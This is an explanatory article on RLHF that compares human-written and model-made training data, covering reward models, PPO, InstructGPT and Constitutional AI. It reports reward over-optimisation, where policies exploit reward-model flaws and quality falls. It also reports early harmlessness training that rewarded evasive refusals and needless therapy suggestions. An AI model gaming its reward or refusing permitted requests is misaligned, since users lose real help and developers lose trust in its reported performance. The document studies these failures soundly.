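# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: human-written and synthetic training data compared

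## Where people and models can supply the training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and most developers of chat assistants have since built on the same sequence of steps. Those steps require many instructions, example answers, and judgments comparing answers. In the first systems, people had to supply the examples and judgments because no model could do either job well enough. Models now do much of both at a small fraction of the price. The effect on the finished assistant depends on which part of the data a model supplied and what kind of mistakes it made.

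### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of writing, most of it from the web. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, answered in two sentences.

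Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings about the first part of that change. A developer collects demonstrations, each an instruction paired with an answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The loss for one demonstration, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y$ is the answer, which has $T$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, treated as a rule for choosing the next token, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. A demonstrated token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

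Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but Lambert explains that developers mask the instruction so that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The policy therefore learns to write like the person or model that wrote the answers, while the instructions determine which topics it practises on.

Good demonstrations are slow to write, and they contain no examples of what to avoid. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where no single answer is correct. The next step is therefore to collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same instruction and a label recording which is better. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of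 preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

A preference label is only relative. In *Preference Data*, another part of his book, Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just less bad than the other.

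To turn such verdicts into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

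The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) for instruction $x$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the winner's score is 1.10 higher, the probability is 75%, or odds of three to one. The gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

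The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model, remove the output layer that produces token probabilities and attach one that produces a single number. For each preference pair they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\phi$ its adjustable numbers. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.29 when the winner leads by 1.10, and 1.39 when it trails by as much.

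In the last step the policy answers fresh instructions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over instructions $x$ from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away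 from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

The exact solution to this problem is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, which depends strongly on $\beta$. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1.10, optimisation multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by about 3 when $\beta = 1$, and by about $3^{10}$, or 59,000, when $\beta = 0.1$.

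PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples new answers from the model being trained and limits the size of each update, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on stored preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. By 2026 leading developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no preference data is needed, but tone, safety and helpfulness can't be checked this way.

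### Instructions, answers and labels

A person or a model can fill each of three roles in this process: writing the instructions, writing the answers, and labelling which answer in a pair is better. The names RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) refer only to who does the labelling, so either method can use instructions and answers written by people or models.

Researchers call a model that does the labelling a judge model. The developer gives it a prompt containing the instruction, the two answers marked A and B, and usually some criteria, and uses its choice as the label. Early systems compared the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "A" and "B"; newer ones usually have it write out reasoning before it picks. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) represents this by replacing the probability that a human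 evaluator prefers one answer with the judge's approximation of that probability. Developers also use judge models to grade finished systems, so a model can learn a judge's fault in training and then score well because of it when the same judge grades it.

Some preference pairs need no judge. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and once without it. The poem that follows the instruction becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one. The label is synthetic, but it comes from how the pair was built rather than from an opinion about quality.

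Most datasets called "synthetic" combine human and model sources, as do many called "human". For example, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions for *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of the RLHF process. The instructions came from Alpaca, a dataset that a model had written from a small set of human examples, and a fine-tuned model wrote the answers. In a parallel version, models also supplied the labels.

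| Dataset | Instructions | Answers | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots (demonstrations) | People | People | None |
| InstructGPT (preference pairs) | People | Model | People |
| Alpaca (demonstrations) | Model, from human examples | Model | None |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | Model | Model | People |
| AlpacaFarm, simulated version | Model | Model | Model |
| Constitutional AI (harmlessness pairs) | People and models | Model | Model, following principles that people wrote |

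Only No Robots uses a single kind of source throughout. Even the simulated version of AlpacaFarm depends indirectly on human examples, and in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people still choose the principles on which the labels are based.

Models have also taken over the three roles at different speeds. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. He says academic researchers often report that models' preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

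### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse, which would explain why the laboratories keep paying for human data. Noise here means random mistakes, such as a tired labeller clicking the wrong button. Bias means mistakes that lean the same way every time. The two are hard to tell apart in a single label, but random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, while biased ones do not.

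If the better of two answers is truly preferred 75% of the time, the reward gap between them is 1.10 in log-odds. If a quarter of the labels then flip at random, the better answer wins when a correct label survives or a wrong one flips, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of the time. Dubois and colleagues flipped the same share of their simulated labels to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. At this rate, the gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51 but still favors the better answer.

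More data repairs most of the damage. A developer needs about five times as many labels to distinguish 62.5% from an even split as confidently as 75%, which is expensive but possible. The learned gap still stays too small no matter how many labels the developer collects, so the policy moves in the right direction but less than it should for a given $\beta$.

Random flips do even less harm when the labels are used to rank finished models. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a true win rate of 60% becomes 55% and one of 70% becomes 60%, so the models stay in the same order. Dubois and colleagues therefore left the flips out of their evaluation, but they found that variability mattered in training. Policies trained on human labels over-optimise, meaning that their reward rises while their answers get worse. Training on labels from a single consistent GPT-4 judge, without the flips or a varied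 pool of simulated annotators, did not reproduce this effect.

If a judge model replaces the noisy people, it might never click the wrong button but still add a fixed bonus of 1.5 to the longer answer. When the better answer is shorter, its true lead of 1.10 becomes a deficit of 0.40, and the judge picks it only 40% of the time. The judge likewise favours the worse answer in every pair where the better answer is shorter and its true lead is smaller than the bonus. Collecting a million more labels would estimate the 40% more precisely but would not remove the bias.

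Optimisation then enlarges the mistake. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 165 if the reward model has learned from the noisy labels, but multiplies the odds of the *worse* answer by about 55 if it has learned from the biased ones. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, good average accuracy on existing pairs does not guarantee good results after optimisation, because the policy moves towards exactly those answers that the reward model overrates, such as long-winded ones.

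Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a formula that puts noise and bias on one scale. It measures the expected squared error of a training step, that is, how far the adjustment computed from a batch of labels lies from the one that unlimited human labels would give. Two special cases are enough here:

$$\text{human labels only: } \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{model labels only: } B^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N}$$

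The batch holds $n$ human labels or $N$ model labels. The variances $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ measure how much the adjustment varies from one example to the next, and $B$ is the size of the judge's systematic error. More labels shrink $\sigma_h^2/n$ and $\sigma_m^2/N$ but don't change $B^2$, so once $n$ exceeds $\sigma_h^2/B^2$, no number of model labels can match the human ones. A good judge has a small $B$, so reaching that threshold may take more human labels than any realistic budget can buy, in which case model labels are a better use of the money.

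Adding a few human labels does little. Combining 1,000 of them with 99,000 from the judge that favors longer answers leaves the better answer's share at about 40%. Xia and colleagues warn that such mixtures do not in general correct a judge's bias. They propose having the judge also label the human-labelled pairs, estimating its systematic error from the disagreements, and subtracting that estimate from the training loss.

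Agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased in one direction. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time and that the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time, but neither figure distinguishes between the two kinds of error. The PRISM pair is similarly ambiguous because GPT-4's answer was both correct and much longer. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to favour length even if every label is right.

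The rule also oversimplifies human data. Lambert himself lists biases in human preference data, including a preference for flattery, for long answers and for answers that open well. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares the two kinds of preference data at equal cost, cites evidence that an assertive manner sways annotators. Like a judge's errors, these do not average out. The formulas above also treat human labels as correct by definition, which sets their bias to zero, but annotators from one country may be a poor guide to what users in another want.

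Some of the judges' biases are easy to neutralise. Xia and colleagues note that judges favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. A developer can turn the order bias into noise by shuffling the answers, because the favoured position then holds the better answer only half the time, but shuffling does not reduce the bias towards longer answers.

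So the rule is a heuristic about where errors usually lie, with no measured error rates for either source. The size of a judge's bias, and whether it outweighs the noise in human labels, depend on the task and the judge, and can only be determined by training models on both kinds of data and comparing them.

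## InstructGPT: people write the examples and rank the answers

In early 2022, people still did most of the work that models have since taken over. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT. OpenAI trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). People wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and graded the finished models, while the models supplied only the answers that people ranked.

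### The labellers and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers, wrote replies to sensitive requests, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 labellers who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. This screening can reduce noise, but it also selects people who share the researchers' judgment, including their biases.

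The chosen labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent random slips, each labeller would be wrong about one time in six. Some of the disagreement was surely real difference of opinion, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rate. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening and used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not clearly make labellers more consistent. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so it could not use a majority vote to catch mistakes in them.

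| Dataset | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference pairs. Four ranked answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the reward model's training data had roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

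Labellers had to write the first prompts themselves because GPT-3's users rarely sent it plain instructions. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on that material and let customers try it in a web interface called the Playground. The customers' prompts made up most of the later data. Nearly half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for brainstorming. About 96% of the data was in English.

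OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It therefore graded InstructGPT by a somewhat different standard from the one used in training.

### PPO, one token at a time

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Earlier methods in the same family made one update per batch of samples, then discarded it. Making several updates on one batch requires fewer samples, but it often changed the policy so much that performance collapsed. PPO limits how much the policy changes so that it can reuse each batch for several updates.

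Each round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning began with 512 customer prompts. The current policy generated an answer to each, sampling each token from its own probabilities. A reward model with 6 billion parameters then gave each complete answer a single score.

The KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the SFT model, applies to every token. The reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

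OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. A token that has become twice as likely as it was under the SFT model adds 0.014 to the penalty, so a hundred such tokens add 1.39, which is more than the reward gap of 1.10 that corresponds to a three-to-one preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI project whose method InstructGPT followed, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write that the penalty not only prevents drift but also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

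One score at the end does not show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict from any point in an answer how much reward is still to come. OpenAI started this network from a copy of the reward model. The advantage of a token is, in its simplest form, the reward that actually followed minus the prediction:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} R_k - V(x, y_{<t})$$

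If the value function predicted 0.5 and the answer went on to receive 2.5, the advantage is +2, and training should make that token more likely. OpenAI used a refinement that also draws on the predictions at later tokens, which can make the estimate less noisy. The value function is another large network, so storing and training it takes a lot of memory and computation. Lambert explains that GRPO, a newer relative of PPO, has no value function. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average.

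PPO next compares the policy under revision with the frozen copy that wrote the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{maximise the average of}\;\; \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function raises any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ and lowers any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. OpenAI used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

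Suppose that updates raise a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, a ratio of 1.5, and that clipping caps the ratio at 1.2. With an advantage of +2, the unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped one is 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, which stays at 2.4 if the probability rises further, so the token stops contributing to the policy's update once its probability passes 0.24. With an advantage of −2, the products are −3.0 and −2.4, and PPO takes −3.0, the unclipped one. The updates have made a bad token more likely, and the objective still pushes its probability back down.

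Clipping works the same way when a probability falls. If the token's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.10, PPO stops lowering it when the token's advantage is −2 but raises it again when the advantage is +2. Clipping therefore removes any gain from moving a probability too far in the right direction, while still letting PPO correct any move in the wrong direction.

The clip limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not how much it changes over the whole run. After each round the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so a probability that rises by the full 20% each time goes from 0.20 to about 0.50 in five rounds. A probability can also change by more than 20% within a round, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point throughout the run.

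Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task. The networks were tiny, and training made repeated passes over each batch. InstructGPT's training made a single pass over each batch, in eight parts of 64 answers, so its policy had less chance to drift from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the clip probably mattered less.

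### Gains with people, losses on benchmarks

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen worked examples.

InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, labellers found made-up facts in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

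The other measurements are less uniform. The table gives automatic scores for the largest models. "PPO-ptx" is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. The SQuAD, DROP and translation rows use prompts with worked examples unless marked otherwise.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
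| Toxicity, told to be biased (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Although the training labels in this experiment all came from people, the TruthfulQA scores in the table came from models trained to grade the answers, and these scores make the gain look enormous. Human graders found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators in their acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic measures overstated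 PPO's gains.

InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, about equally toxic text without such an instruction, and much more toxic text when instructed to be biased. Training it to follow instructions had also made it better at following harmful ones. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

PPO by itself damaged some of GPT-3's older skills, a cost known as the alignment tax. The SQuAD score fell by almost 18 points. OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective:

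$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The pretraining term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI set its weight, $\gamma$, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy wrote. Adding these texts restored performance on SQuAD completely and on translation mostly, and labellers liked the resulting model about as much as one trained with plain PPO. OpenAI also tried strengthening the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but with $\beta$ at 100 times its normal value, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply.

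Supervised fine-tuning also contributed to the decline. With no worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 before reinforcement learning, and mixing in pretraining data did not restore it.

Later work makes the alignment tax look less inevitable. Lambert reviews experiments from 2025 in which reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than SFT did. In one, Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate city streets with compass directions and tested them with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after SFT. Lambert attributes the general pattern to on-policy data, because a policy trained on its own answers is less likely to move away from its existing behaviour. InstructGPT's PPO also learned from its own answers and still lost more than SFT on most of these benchmarks, so on-policy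 data isn't enough to prevent the loss. The results might differ because InstructGPT optimised a learned reward, whereas the navigation task has a definite goal, or because InstructGPT's training prompts looked little like the benchmarks.

### How much was imitation, and how much was PPO?

Labellers liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with worked examples, then the SFT model, and the PPO model most. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with the SFT model of the same size.

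The choice of instructions mattered more than the number of examples when OpenAI compared its SFT model with two other fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. The SFT model was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The other two were each trained on about a million examples, one from FLAN and the other from T0, which are collections of academic language tasks recast as instructions. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. Both collections lean towards classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

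By the automatic measure, which is suspect, SFT raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 28% to 52%, but the share that were both true and informative barely changed. Many of the additional true answers must have been uninformative. Almost all the gain in answers that were both true and informative came from PPO.

The 73.4% may not be due to the PPO algorithm alone, because the PPO model also had much more data behind it. It drew on rankings for 33,000 prompts, which were used for the SFT model only to choose the best checkpoint. Its PPO training also used only customers' prompts, the source of the test prompts, while 89% of the SFT prompts came from labellers. A fair test of the algorithm would compare it with an SFT model given more demonstrations for customers' prompts, collected with the same labelling budget. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their summarisation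 work, where a large demonstration baseline was too expensive.

Their results suggest that feedback adds something imitation can't easily match. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from length, though. For their 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

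### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model learns what its labellers were told to value, which can have unwanted side effects. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model probably learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

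Optimisation can turn a minor flaw of this sort into a major one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with starting probabilities of 49% each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, at 2%, and its quality is only 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the rare answer has that feature, and has it in full, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The exact solution from the previous section then gives these averages as the KL penalty weakens:

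| $\beta$ | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

At first the policy mainly shifts from the mediocre common answer to the good one, and quality improves. Later it mostly gives the rare answer. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would see nothing wrong.

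Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained summarising policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, and labellers compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In the InstructGPT experiments, labellers also gave low ratings to policies trained with no KL penalty, as well as to those trained with $\beta = 2$. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

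Measuring the whole curve with people would have required an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a model play the part of the labellers. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, had it label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they ran PPO against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell along a curve that they could fit closely:

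$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its initial version $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its initial version but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

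In their analysis, if a reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but quality would keep rising with the reward. The fall in quality requires something else, such as a bias that grows worse among the unusual answers that optimisation finds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that mistakes in ranking the very best answers cause most of the damage.

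How far can a developer safely push? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, only more labels help, and they help slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%. The same form held when the labels were noisy.

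However, a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, with the divergence still below 0.01. By the end, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words.

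Lambert slightly overstates the case when he calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error in the reward does no harm, because it leaves every comparison unchanged. Errors do harm when they favour answers that optimisation can reach. In practice they often do, and not only with PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods.

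### No synthetic arm

The InstructGPT experiment shows that this much human data, from these people, was enough to make a small model more useful to them than a far larger one. It can't show that human data was necessary, because OpenAI never trained a version of InstructGPT on model-written demonstrations or model-made preference labels. It also can't show that PPO was necessary, because DPO did not yet exist.

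The evaluation is also limited because most of the graders belonged to the team that had produced the training data. The unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the rest with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training set. These results rule out simple overfitting to individuals, but not biases that both groups shared, such as a preference for long or cautious answers. They also do not show whether users could tell when an answer was wrong, which later studies of OpenAI's models examined.

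Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model and defined quality as whatever that model preferred. Their curves therefore show what happens when a policy exploits the gap between a reward model and its labeller, but not how much a model labeller's preferences differ from those of human labellers.

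## Constitutional AI: safety training with model-made judgments

When OpenAI's labellers ranked answers for InstructGPT, they put helpfulness first. Anthropic asked its own workers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and training on the harm labels led its model to dodge sensitive questions. Later in 2022, Anthropic had a model judge harm instead, using a short list of written principles. OpenAI has since developed versions of this method with much more detailed rules.

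### The human labels that rewarded evasion

Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, usually called HH for "helpful and harmless", came from open-ended chats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked mostly to models with 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply. The conversation continued from that harmful reply, but the dataset recorded the other reply as the better one. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

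Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic decided whom to keep by reading workers' conversations for variety and sophistication. It did not screen their labels, and it mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The labels were noisy. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups made random errors at the same rate, each would be wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. Anthropic also had workers review each other's conversations, but workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so agreement was a poor guide to quality.

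The evasive answers had causes other than noise. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two, so it usually won the comparison. It is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a sensitive request. The policy could not learn a good way to handle such a request from this data, because workers kept steering the conversation towards the worse reply. After the first turn, the data therefore contained hardly any examples of what Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

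This is bias rather than noise, and it came from the instructions Anthropic gave its workers. The helpfulness labels strongly favored the opposite behavior. Reward models trained on only one of the two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but it did not change the harmlessness labels.

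### One prompt through every stage

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. The "constitution" was a set of short instructions in plain English, 16 for rewriting answers and 16 for comparing them. One of the paper's example prompts is "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?"

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. This assistant answered the question by advising the user to go when the shop was busy and to take small items.

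The researchers next drew one of the 16 principles at random and asked the same model to critique its answer by identifying what was harmful in it, then to revise the answer accordingly. The first critique was that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. The first revision said that stealing was unethical and illegal, and suggested assistance programmes and food banks.

The researchers repeated this three more times, drawing a new principle each time. The second critique described the revised answer as "perfect", and the second revision barely changed it. The third critique was that the answer needed stronger condemnation, and the new answer ended with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the final version left out the law. The principle drawn that time was presumably the one about child-friendly answers.

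Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later revisions made only small improvements. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without them. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but that is a weak reason if the reasoning is often wrong.

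The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers. They had four revisions for each of 182,831 red-team prompts, or about 731,000 in total. To preserve helpfulness, they added two ordinary answers from the helpful assistant for each of 135,296 other prompts. A training example built from the theft question would contain only the question and a revised answer, without the original advice, the critique or the principle.

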